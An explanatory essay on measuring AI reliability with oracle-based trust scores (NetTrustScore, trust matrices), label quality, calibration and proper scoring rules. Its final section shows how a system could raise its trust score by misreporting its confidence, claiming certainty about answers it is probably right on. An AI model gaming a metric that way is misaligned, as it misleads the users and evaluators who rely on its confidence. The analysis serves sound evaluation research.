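# Scoring an AI system's reliability against an oracle that knows every correct answer, and the limits of that standard

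## The oracle and what an evaluator wants from it

People who use an AI system to read X-rays, answer legal questions or write software need to know how far they can rely on its output. The usual test is to ask the system a set of questions and count the right answers. That count ignores the confidence, a number between 0 and 1, that many systems attach to each answer. Users who don't have time to check everything use this number to decide which answers to check, so they will probably check a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.3 and probably accept one with a confidence of 0.99.

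*How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which an unbiased oracle knows every answer in advance. The oracle questions an actor, which may be a person or a machine, and observes how confident the actor is when right and when wrong. The paper assumes that we trust an actor less the more confident it is about a wrong answer, and also the less confident it is about a right one. From these two assumptions it derives a family of scores, starting with a score for a single answer. That score equals the actor's confidence in the answer if the answer is right, and one minus that confidence if it is wrong.

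The first assumption is easy to accept, but the second is more debatable, because hesitating over a hard question can be appropriate even when the answer turns out to be right.

### Ten quiz questions

Most of the vocabulary fits into one small example. Suppose a system takes this quiz:

| Question | System's answer | Confidence | Answer key | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 0.8 | Sydney | Canberra |
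| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | 0.8 | Au | Au |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot | 0.8 | George Eliot | George Eliot |
| Largest ocean | Pacific | 0.8 | Pacific | Pacific |
| Capital of Turkey | Istanbul | 0.8 | Ankara | Ankara |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | 1989 | 0.6 | 1989 | 1989 |
| Square root of 169 | 13 | 0.6 | 13 | 13 |
| Longest river in Africa | Nile | 0.6 | Nile | Nile |
| Capital of Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | 0.6 | Brasília | Brasília |
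| Composer of *The Magic Flute* | Haydn | 0.6 | Mozart | Mozart |

Each entry in the fourth column is a reference answer (machine learning researchers usually say "label"), and the whole column is the answer key. The last column is the ground truth, meaning the correct answers. The two columns differ only in the first row, where whoever typed the key made a mistake. An evaluator who marks from the key therefore gives the system six out of ten, while the oracle gives it seven.

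Published usage is looser than this. University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes the standard method, in which human experts label examples and their labels are called ground truth. The official definition of accuracy also allows for either kind of answer. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, adopts an international standard that defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". The choice between the two changes the mark for only one of the ten quiz questions, the capital of Australia.

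Medical researchers call the procedure that produces an answer key a reference standard. *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (EQUATOR Network, 2015) defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and reserves the term "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. The best available method can be poor. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation at the root tips of teeth, describes labels with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. The labels therefore identify only 27% of the teeth that histopathology shows to be diseased. If a system found every diseased tooth, nearly three quarters of its correct findings would be marked as false alarms.

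Calibration is agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. The quiz system gave five answers with confidence 0.8 and five with confidence 0.6. By the oracle's marking, four of the first group and three of the second are right, so the system is perfectly calibrated on this quiz. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence and finding the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages the gaps in proportion to group size and subtracts the result from 1. The quiz system scores 1 under the oracle. Under the faulty key, a mistyped capital city makes one right answer in the 0.8 group count as wrong. That group falls to three right out of five, a gap of 0.2 across half the questions, so the same answers now score 0.9 and the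 system looks overconfident.

This happens in real tests too. Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools) on τ-bench, where the agents handle customer-service requests. Another team had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The agents' measured calibration was markedly better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

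A system can be well calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to check. A second system that gave the same ten answers, each with confidence 0.7, would also be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't show which three were wrong. This system lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats both discrimination and calibration as components of predictability. The first system has a little discrimination. Its seven right answers and three wrong ones can be matched in 21 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the lower in 3, and the same confidence as the wrong answer in 10.

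Ten questions are also far too few to judge a system's reliability. A system that is right 80% of the time on answers it gives with 0.8 confidence will get exactly four out of five such answers right only about 41% of the time. The oracle marks answers without error, but it still has to ask many questions.

### Knowledge and fairness

The oracle has two powers that are easy to confuse. It knows every correct answer, and it has no bias, so its verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct.

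An evaluator needs an oracle to be both knowledgeable and fair, and it can be one without the other. Suppose a quizmaster has a flawless answer key and a nephew among the contestants. Asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, the nephew and a stranger both answer "George somebody", but she gives the point only to her nephew. Marking with the names covered would prevent this favoritism. A second quizmaster has never met the contestants and already covers their names, but he marks strictly from a key that lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, so everyone who wrote Canberra loses a point. He needs a better key.

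Medical researchers who follow the STARD guideline describe the reference standard and their reasons for choosing it. They report separately whether the people applying it could see the results of the test under evaluation, because even an excellent radiologist who knows the AI system's conclusion may drift towards it.

But hiding the system's output doesn't guarantee an independent judge. According to the review of dental AI, a study can satisfy every item of the usual guidelines even if its labels come from experts who read the same X-ray image as the system. Even impartial experts will miss whatever the image doesn't show, and the system will get credit for missing it too.

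### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

Wong and colleagues phrase their assumptions in terms of the trust that "one has" in an actor. Trust in this sense is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction, and that both trust and trustworthiness depend on context. For example, someone may trust a colleague with the accounts but not with the car.

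In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trust and trustworthiness relative to a "contract", a stated behaviour such as answering correctly. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model if they believe it has that capability and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Either can exist without the other. If people trust a model because it has an attractive interface, their trust would not change if its predictions were made worse behind the scenes. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted. They propose testing for it by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

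Some philosophers think trust requires more than reliability. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) recounts Russell Hardin's view that trusting someone involves believing that one's own interests are part of theirs, and Karen Jones's view that it involves optimism about the other's goodwill. On either account, even a long record of right answers supports only reliance, the attitude people have towards a good thermometer. The oracle doesn't assess goodwill, so the "trust" in the 2020 scores is best read as reliance.

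NIST adopts an engineering definition of reliability, under which an item is reliable if it does what is required of it without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. NIST treats reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, along with safety, security, privacy, accountability and fairness. *Update Opacity* (2026) similarly holds that trustworthiness includes more than correct functioning. For a system that answers questions, reliability depends on how often it is right and how predictably.

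Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy altogether. They divide it into consistency (the same result when a task is repeated), robustness (stable performance when the wording or surroundings change), predictability (confidence that tracks success) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). They make this separation because two agents with the same success rate can behave very differently, with one failing on the same few tasks every time and the other failing at random. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models, but overall reliability had improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy.

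An oracle sees whether each answer is right and what confidence came with it, so it can measure accuracy, calibration and discrimination, at least for the questions it asks. It could also measure consistency by asking the same question several times, and robustness by rewording the question, though the scoring in the 2020 paper needs only one answer to each. It can observe trustworthiness only in part. Right answers are evidence about the contract to answer correctly, but not about privacy or what an agent did on the way to a correct result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring an agent's whole course of action because the final result can hide so much. Even what the oracle can observe is visible mainly in testing. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues, 2023) points out that checking correctness requires a ground truth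 reference, which is usually unavailable once a system is in use.

The oracle cannot observe trust, because trust is a fact about users. It also cannot trust anyone itself. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust requires risk, and someone who is already sure of the answer and doesn't depend on the AI system takes none. The oracle is always in that position. A score taken from its viewpoint therefore measures how well the system's confidence is placed. Whether people would trust the system accordingly is a separate question, for which Wong and colleagues turn to experiments in social psychology.

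### The test oracle in software

Software engineers had been working with a more limited kind of oracle for four decades. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. In the simplest case it is the expected result, and Kaner recalls in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that he first learned the term in this sense. If a program is supposed to square numbers and the tester feeds it 3, the test oracle accepts 9 and rejects everything else. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the expression to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

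Few programs can be checked so easily. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no test oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. One of her examples is a program someone writes to find an answer nobody knows, since anyone who could check the output would not have needed the program.

Barr and colleagues define a ground truth oracle, G, which always gives the right verdict on any behaviour, and add that nobody can know G except in the most trivial cases. A practical test oracle, D, is sound if it accepts only behaviour that G accepts, and complete if it accepts all behaviour that G accepts. For the squaring program, a check that the output is not negative is complete but unsound, because it passes every true square and also passes 5 as the square of 3. A quizmaster who rejects "Brasilia" because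 it lacks an accent applies an incomplete test, since the answer is correct. Barr and colleagues note that a test oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete.

Their survey also shows where engineers get test oracles. Of 694 publications between 1978 and 2012, 317 dealt with formal specifications of what a program should do and 245 with other material, such as an earlier version of the same program. Another 76 relied on faults that are obvious without any specification, such as a crash. The remaining 56 dealt with how to cope without an automatic test oracle, in which case the last resort is for a person to judge the output.

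Nothing guarantees that the labels used in machine learning are right, although having them appears to solve the oracle problem. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) observes that a conventional developer can write the program first and settle the expected outputs later, whereas a system that learns from labelled examples cannot exist until somebody has supplied the labels. Those labels serve as the expected outputs in both training and testing, so "the oracle is the data", as *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) puts it.

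Liem and Panichella looked for problems in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard test gives each picture one of a thousand labels. They ran four well-known vision models on 50,000 of the pictures. For 2,269 pictures (4.5%), none of the models had the reference label among its five best guesses. Some of these will be mistakes by the models. Others may come from the labels, since the thousand categories include both "laptop" and "notebook", and a photograph of several objects still gets a single label.

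Wong and colleagues also took their test questions, 2,500 photographs, from ImageNet. They write *z* for the oracle's answer to question *x*, and they set *z* to each photograph's ImageNet label. Their scores therefore measure how well the confidence of four image-recognition networks tracked whether their answers matched ImageNet's labels.

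## The trust scores built on the oracle

Wong and colleagues wanted scores that are simple to compute and easy for a person to interpret. All of them start from question-answer trust, the score of a single answer. If *C* is the system's confidence in its answer, the question-answer trust of that answer is

- *C*ᵅ if the answer matches the oracle's,
- (1 − *C*)ᵝ if it doesn't.

In the 2020 experiments both exponents are 1, so they drop out of the formula, and later users have generally kept that setting.

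The exponents let an evaluator make the score stricter. For a system that advises doctors, where a confident wrong diagnosis could harm a patient, Wong and colleagues suggest raising β. With β = 2, the score for a wrong answer given with confidence 0.9 drops from 0.1 to 0.01. But the score for a wrong answer given with confidence 0.5 also drops, from 0.5 to 0.25, so a system that was properly unsure loses credit too. Raising α penalizes hesitation on right answers more heavily. With α = 2, a right answer given with confidence 0.8 earns 0.64 instead of 0.8.

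The psychology experiments that Wong and colleagues cite support the general direction of the formula. Participants judged people who had been overconfident or cautious, then learned how well those people had performed. They thought less of the overconfident people and avoided them as collaborators. They also thought less of cautious people than of confident ones. The setting α = β = 1 assumes that trust should fall in a straight line as confidence in a wrong answer rises, and that hesitation and overconfidence are equally bad. The experiments don't establish either assumption.

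### Eight mushrooms

Suppose an app classifies photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and an oracle marks it on eight of them:

| Mushroom | Oracle's answer | App's answer | Confidence | Question-answer trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edible | edible | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | edible | edible | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | edible | edible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | edible | edible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | edible | poisonous | 0.6 | 0.4 |
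| 6 | poisonous | poisonous | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | poisonous | poisonous | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | poisonous | edible | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The app is right six times out of eight. Its mistake on mushroom 8 could kill whoever eats it, while its mistake on mushroom 5 would only make someone miss a meal. Question-answer trust doesn't measure this difference in harm, and mushroom 8 scores lower only because the app was more confident about it.

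A single score reveals little about how the app handles a whole class of questions, so Wong and colleagues draw a **trust density**, a curve that shows how question-answer trust is distributed within one class. They place a small bell curve on each answer's score and add the curves up. The width of each bell is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of questions, so a class with 100 questions gets bells 0.05 wide. A class of three poisonous mushrooms would get bells 0.29 wide, nearly a third of the scale, and the curve would be too blurred to mean anything. With enough questions, the curve can distinguish a system that scores about 0.5 on every question in a class from one that scores close to 1 on half of them and close to 0 on the rest.

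Each density covers only one class, so it is hard to see which classes are weak. The **trust spectrum** replaces each density with its average and sets the averages side by side. The five edible mushrooms average (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.82, and the three poisonous ones average (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.50. The app is therefore much less dependable on the poisonous mushrooms, which matter most.

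Comparing two systems by their spectra is slow when there are hundreds of classes, so Wong and colleagues define the **NetTrustScore**, which averages the spectrum and weights each class by how often it occurs. For the app it is 5/8 × 0.82 + 3/8 × 0.50 = 0.70, the same as the plain average of the eight scores in the table. An evaluator can also compute it separately for the six right answers (0.85) and the two wrong ones (0.25).

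None of these averages shows which class the app mistakes for which. Hryniowski, Wang and Wong (2020), in *Where Does Trust Break Down?*, introduced the **trust matrix** to fill that gap. It has a row for each answer the oracle can give and a column for each answer the system can give, and every cell holds the average question-answer trust for that combination:

| | App: edible | App: poisonous |
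|---|---|---|
| **Oracle: edible** | 0.925 | 0.40 |
| **Oracle: poisonous** | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Right answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The matrix shows why poisonous mushrooms score 0.50, which combines two fairly good answers with one very confident mistake. But it doesn't show how many answers are in each cell. The 0.925 comes from four mushrooms and the 0.10 from one, so an evaluator should read the matrix alongside a table of counts.

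Each cell of the matrix is also an average, so it can hide the same variety as before. Hryniowski and colleagues therefore split the trust density of a class into two **conditional trust densities**, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. They scale each curve by its share of the answers, so the two add up to the original density.

The meaning of an overlap between the curves for right and wrong answers depends on where it falls on the scale. When Hryniowski and colleagues drew these curves for photographs labelled "monitor", much of ResNet-50's curve for wrong answers overlapped with its curve for right ones. They describe this as undesirable because it makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart. That is true here because the overlap lies near the middle, where a question-answer trust of 0.5 means a confidence of 0.5 whether the answer is right or wrong. An overlap near the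 top would be desirable. A right answer that scores 0.9 was given with confidence 0.9, and a wrong answer with the same score was given with confidence 0.1, so a user could easily separate them. The curves can also be far apart when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the right answers all score 0.9 and the wrong ones all score 0.1, the system gave every answer with confidence 0.9.

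### Which questions belong to a class, and how much they count

The papers are inconsistent about how to sort questions into classes. Wong and colleagues define a trust density over all questions "answered as a given answer *z*", which suggests the system's answer, but in their notation *z* is the oracle's answer and *y* is the system's. Hryniowski and colleagues change the definition to questions answered as *y*, but their "monitor" example includes all photographs for which the oracle's answer is "monitor", regardless of the network's answer.

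Grouping the mushrooms by the app's answer instead of the oracle's changes the average for each group but not the NetTrustScore, which is 0.70 either way. When grouped by the oracle's answer, the edible mushrooms average 0.82 and the poisonous ones 0.50. When grouped by the app's answer, the "edible" group contains mushrooms 1 to 4 and mushroom 8 and averages 0.76, while the "poisonous" group contains mushrooms 5 to 7 and averages 0.60.

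A developer who wants to know how well the app classifies poisonous mushrooms needs the first grouping. The second is more relevant to someone in a wood who knows only that the app has answered "edible". A study that reports a trust density or a trust spectrum should state which grouping it used.

The NetTrustScore also depends on the mix of questions in the test, because Wong and colleagues assume that every question is equally likely to come up. If 95% of the mushrooms that people photograph are edible, and the app performs on each class as it did in the test, its score rises from 0.70 to 0.80. If half are poisonous, it falls to 0.66. An oracle that knows every answer can't supply the right weights, because they depend on what users will ask.

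### Four networks and 2,500 photographs

Wong and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a large network designed for accuracy, and three much smaller networks designed for efficiency. They took each network's confidence from its softmax output. Softmax is a final step that turns the network's raw scores for all the classes into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the largest number is the network's answer, and that number is its confidence. The same formulas would work with other measures of confidence, which could give the same network a different trust score.

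With ImageNet's labels in the oracle's place, the 2,500 photographs gave these results:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Right answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 3.26 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 1.32 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.29 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
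| ResNet-50 | 23.65 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The last column follows from the three before it. ResNet-50 was right on 75.6% of the photographs, with a mean score of 0.887, and wrong on 24.4%, with a mean score of 1 − 0.565 = 0.435. Its NetTrustScore should therefore be

0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565) ≈ 0.777,

which agrees with the published 0.776 apart from rounding. The same calculation reproduces the other three scores. So with α = β = 1 and equal weights, the NetTrustScore contains nothing beyond accuracy and the two mean confidences. In this experiment it also ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy does.

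The gaps between the networks are smaller, however. ResNet-50 leads MobileNet-V2 by 6.9 percentage points in accuracy but by only 0.037 in NetTrustScore. Wong and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50's overconfidence when it is wrong. That is only part of the explanation, as becomes clear if MobileNet-V2's figures change into ResNet-50's one at a time:

- Raising accuracy from 68.7% to 75.6% adds about 0.023.
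- Raising mean confidence in right answers from 0.845 to 0.887 adds about 0.032.
- Raising mean confidence in wrong answers from 0.493 to 0.565 takes away about 0.018.

The extra accuracy adds so little because a wrong answer from MobileNet-V2 already scores about 0.51 on average, compared with 0.845 for a right one. So correcting a wrong answer adds only about a third of a point. More than half of ResNet-50's gains over MobileNet-V2 come from its greater confidence when it is right.

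Hryniowski and colleagues compared the same two networks on right and wrong answers separately. ResNet-50 scores higher on right answers (0.887 against 0.845), and MobileNet-V2 scores higher on wrong ones (0.507 against 0.435). ResNet-50 leads overall because it scores higher on right answers and gives fewer wrong ones. Hryniowski and colleagues still consider MobileNet-V2's behaviour on wrong answers desirable, because a person or a second system can more easily catch mistakes made with low confidence.

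The evidence for this advantage is modest. MobileNet-V2's mean confidence is 0.352 higher when it is right than when it is wrong, and for ResNet-50 the difference is 0.322. Someone deciding which answers to check needs to know how much the confidences for right and wrong answers overlap, and the averages don't show that. MobileNet-V2 also makes more mistakes, about 31 in every 100 answers compared with 24 for ResNet-50, and its lower confidence in those answers can prevent harm only if someone checks them.

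In the more detailed scores, all four networks did badly on "screen" and "monitor", two labels that are hard to keep apart. The networks differed most on "hammer", where ResNet-50 did much better than the rest. MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 had almost the same average for "hammer" but very different trust densities. MobileNet-V2's scores bunched at both ends of the scale, while ShuffleNet-V2's lay mostly in the middle and upper parts. A developer who looked only at the trust spectrum would think the two networks were equally dependable on hammers, although MobileNet-V2 makes more of the confident mistakes that a user is likely to miss.

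ResNet-50 had the best NetTrustScore of the four networks, but it also had trouble with "screen". Its trust density for that class has two separate peaks, one at very low trust. Wong and colleagues suggest checking whether the photographs in the low-trust peak have something in common, which could point to a fault in the network or the dataset.

The trust matrices identify particular confusions. The Next Web's *These new metrics help grade AI models’ trustworthiness* (2020) explains two that Hryniowski and colleagues marked for ResNet-50. The network mistook a switch for a street sign with high confidence, so that cell scores low. It mistook a water bottle for a laptop with low confidence, so that cell scores high even though the answer is wrong. Hryniowski and colleagues recommend collecting more training data for high-confidence confusions and suggest that a second classifier could resolve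 the low-confidence ones. ResNet-50 made only about 610 mistakes, spread over many possible pairs of classes, so many cells probably depend on very few photographs. A developer should look at those photographs before acting on a cell's score.

### What later studies put in the oracle's place

Wong, Hryniowski and Wang (2020), in *Insights into Fairness through Trust*, applied the scores to a small network that predicts whether credit-card holders will default. The oracle was the record of who had defaulted in a dataset of 30,000 clients in Taiwan. The network was right 70.9% of the time and had a NetTrustScore of 0.618, with 0.734 for right answers and 0.335 for wrong ones.

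The researchers call this network quite overconfident, but its 0.335 isn't comparable with ResNet-50's 0.435. With only two possible answers, a network that picks the likelier one always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a wrong answer can never score above 0.5. The network's confidence was still a poor guide to its mistakes, averaging 0.734 when it was right and 0.665 when it was wrong.

The same study averaged question-answer trust by demographic group. Men and women had similar scores. Clients aged 50 and over scored 3.6% lower than those in their twenties, and clients with a high-school education scored 2% lower than those who had been to graduate school. The researchers treat these gaps as possible signs of bias worth investigating. The age gap could mean that the network is wrong more often about older clients, or only that it is less confident when it is right about them. A regulator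 would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the group averages.

Several medical studies, most of them led from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, have used the scores since then. Lee, Rahul and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging*, trained a network to classify burns by depth. Doctors who judge depth by sight and touch are right only 50–80% of the time, which makes them a poor substitute for an oracle. The researchers instead burned the skin of dead pigs with a heating patch and labelled each burn by the temperature and duration, so that 200°F for 30 seconds counted as a deep-partial burn. This removes human judgement from the labels, but it assumes that the same heat always produces the same depth of injury.

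Their network had a NetTrustScore of 0.92 when it sorted burns into four groups, and 0.90 when it separated deep-partial burns from the rest. The second figure is an unweighted average of the two class scores, 0.85 and 0.95, although the first class had 80 images and the second had 240. Weighting by the number of images would give about 0.93. Readers comparing NetTrustScores from different papers need to check which average each one used.

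Yanik, Kruger and colleagues (2022), in *Video-based Formative and Summative Assessment of Surgical Tasks using Deep Learning*, used a network to assess videos of medical students cutting a circle out of gauze with keyhole-surgery instruments. In place of an oracle, a cut-off on a score for speed and precision determined whether each attempt was a pass or a fail. The network's trust score was 0.926 on passes and 0.868 on fails, but only about 0.3 in either class when it was wrong. An attempt that just misses the cut-off counts as a fail, just as a hopeless one does. Confidence close to 0.5 is reasonable for borderline attempts, but question-answer trust gives it only about half the maximum score.

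Ainam, Yanik and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Video-Based Assessment of Endotracheal Intubation Skills*, studied people inserting a breathing tube into a manikin. In one of their two tests, the correct answer was whether the attempt succeeded, which required placing the tube in the windpipe and inflating both lungs within three minutes. In the other, it was whether the person was an expert or a novice. That label may not reflect how well the person did on a given attempt, since novices succeeded in 50 of their 74 attempts in the first phase of the study. With a head-mounted camera, the network made only one mistake of each kind when telling experts from novices, so each of its scores for wrong answers comes from a single video.

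The group later added eye-tracking in *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (Ainam, Rahul and colleagues, 2025), which again used the success or failure of each attempt as the correct answer, this time with 454 recordings from 18 people. Information about where the person was looking raised the network's score on successful attempts from 0.741 to 0.906, while its score on unsuccessful ones fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.935. The researchers ask for scores above 0.8 before clinicians accept a model. ResNet-50 would have missed that threshold in 2020, though its task had many more possible answers.

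A person can also supply the correct answers while a system is in use. In *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models*, Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a system that flags doubtful predictions, asks a person to label 15 of the flagged images, and retrains on those labels. They tested it on distorted pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Over 20 rounds, it improved both accuracy and NetTrustScore more than labelling randomly chosen images did.

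The flagging has to work before anybody knows the right answer, so it can't use question-answer trust. Bravo-Rocca and colleagues instead measure how close a new image lies to training examples of the predicted class and to those of the nearest other class. They flag an image if it lies closer to the other class and the network's confidence is between 0.65 and 0.95. Their rule accepts any prediction with confidence above 0.95, so a wrong answer at 0.99 never reaches the person, even though its question-answer trust would be only 0.01.

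All of these systems choose from a fixed list of classes, and The Next Web noted in 2020 that the scores covered only such tasks. Generated text is harder to mark because many different responses can be correct. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) don't use these scores in *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI*. Instead, they compare a small language model with a much larger "expert" model, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They count a token from the small model as correct if the expert produced the same token in the same position.

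Ermilova and colleagues write that the expert is "not treated as an oracle". It is a stronger model that can be wrong, and the comparison measures agreement with it. They combine this comparison with the small model's own confidence statistics to train a classifier that predicts whether a whole response is correct. Training still requires responses labelled correct or incorrect. For computer programs, the researchers could run the code and check its output. For mathematics and medical questions, they relied on reference solutions and automated labelling. Adding the comparison helped most clearly with the programs and medical questions, and gave mixed results in mathematics.

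## Whether the scores are right when the oracle is perfect

Many of the problems in these studies come from what was used in place of the oracle, such as a pass mark or the length of a burn. Even if a perfect oracle marked every answer, the formula could still give wrong scores, because a system may be able to raise its score by misreporting its confidence.

### Certainty beats honesty

Suppose a system has probability *p* of being right and reports confidence *c*. With both exponents at 1, it earns *c* if it is right and 1 − *c* if it is wrong, so its expected score is

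*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*c*.

For any given *p*, this is a straight line in *c*. It slopes upwards if *p* is above 0.5, so the best report is 1, and downwards if *p* is below 0.5, so the best report is 0. At exactly 0.5 the line is flat, so every report does equally well.

If *p* = 0.8, an honest system reports 0.8 and has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A system that gives the same answers but always claims certainty has an expected score of 0.80. Even a system that is right only 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.70 if it always claims certainty, which is higher than the honest system's. Someone who used this score to choose between those last two would pick the one that makes more mistakes and gives no warning about any of them.

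A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when a system reports its true probability of being right. One example is the Brier score, which charges a penalty of (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and *c*² for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The reported confidence *c* affects only the first term, which is smallest when *c* = *p*. The logarithmic score is another example. It gives ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The slope of its expected value is *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), which is zero only at *c* = *p*.

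The table compares the expected scores of a system that is right 80% of the time. It shows one minus the Brier penalty, so higher is better in every column.

| Reported confidence | Question-answer trust | 1 − Brier penalty | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | **0.68** | **0.84** | **−0.50** |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.83 | −0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.93 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −∞ |

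All three scores fit the assumptions that Wong and colleagues started from, since each rises with confidence in a right answer and falls with confidence in a wrong one. They differ in how much they change with confidence. This system is right four times as often as it is wrong. Raising its confidence from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.2 to question-answer trust when it is right and subtracts 0.2 when it is wrong, so trust rises on average. The same change improves the Brier score by 0.04 when the system is right and worsens it by 0.36 when it is wrong, so the Brier score gets worse on average.

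The flaw was known well before 2020. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as its example of an improper rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6, but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. Question-answer trust with both exponents set to 1 equals one minus this penalty.

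A calibrated system gets its best NetTrustScore by rounding each confidence to 1 or 0, whichever is nearer. Claiming certainty about everything can score lower, because some answers are more likely wrong than right. ResNet-50 would have scored 0.756 that way, slightly less than its actual 0.776. The system that took the ten-question quiz was perfectly calibrated by the oracle's marking, and its NetTrustScore is 0.60. Its confidences were all 0.6 or 0.8, and rounding them would have raised its score to 0.70. Under the Brier score, rounding would have lowered its result from 0.80 to 0.70.

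### Changing the exponents

The exponents α and β might seem to offer a way out, but no fixed positive values make the rule proper. With exponents, the expected score is *pc*ᵅ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)ᵝ. If an honest report is to be the best one, the slope of this expression must be zero at *c* = *p*, which requires

α*p*ᵅ = β(1 − *p*)ᵝ

for every *p* between 0 and 1. As *p* approaches 1, the left side approaches α and the right side approaches 0. Since α is positive, the two sides can't stay equal.

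When both exponents are 1 or more, neither *c*ᵅ nor (1 − *c*)ᵝ curves downwards, so their weighted sum is highest at one end of the scale. The sum is *p* at *c* = 1 and 1 − *p* at *c* = 0, so the best report is again 1 for a probable answer and 0 for an improbable one.

This is a problem for the advice to raise β in medicine. A wrong answer given with certainty scores 0, and 0 to any positive power is 0, so a higher β lowers the score only of wrong answers given with some doubt. For the system that is right 80% of the time, raising β from 1 to 2 cuts the expected score of an honest report from 0.68 to 0.648, while the score for claiming certainty stays at 0.80. A hospital that raised β to discourage overconfident diagnoses would therefore increase the advantage of a system that always claims certainty.

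Exponents below 1 do better. With both at 0.5, the best report for the same system is 16/17, or about 0.94, and with both at 0.1 it is about 0.82. As the exponents shrink towards 0, the best report approaches the honest 0.8 and the score, suitably rescaled, approaches the logarithmic score. But without rescaling, all scores move towards 1. With exponents of 0.1, a wrong answer given with confidence 0.9 still scores 0.79, so the score loses the easy interpretation that was one of the two things Wong and colleagues wanted from it.

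An evaluator who wants to penalize confident mistakes severely can use the logarithmic score. Its penalty for a wrong answer is about 2.3 at confidence 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, with no upper limit. A single wrong answer at confidence 1 therefore makes the average score minus infinity, however good the other answers are. There are many milder options, since Predd and colleagues prove that any bounded, smooth, strictly convex function on the interval from 0 to 1 generates a proper rule, provided the rule stays continuous at the two ends.

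### The forecaster who says 70%

Suppose the evidence on Monday evening supports a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, and a forecaster says so. It rains. Scored against an oracle that knew it would rain, the forecast gets 0.70, and the missing 0.30 is counted as hesitancy. A colleague who looked at the same evidence and said rain was certain gets full marks.

The first forecaster did nothing wrong, since it should rain on about 70 of 100 such evenings. A forecaster who says 70% every time will average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but the colleague who is always certain of rain will average 0.70. The second assumption, that a hesitant right answer deserves less trust, is reasonable when the evidence has settled the question, but here it hadn't.

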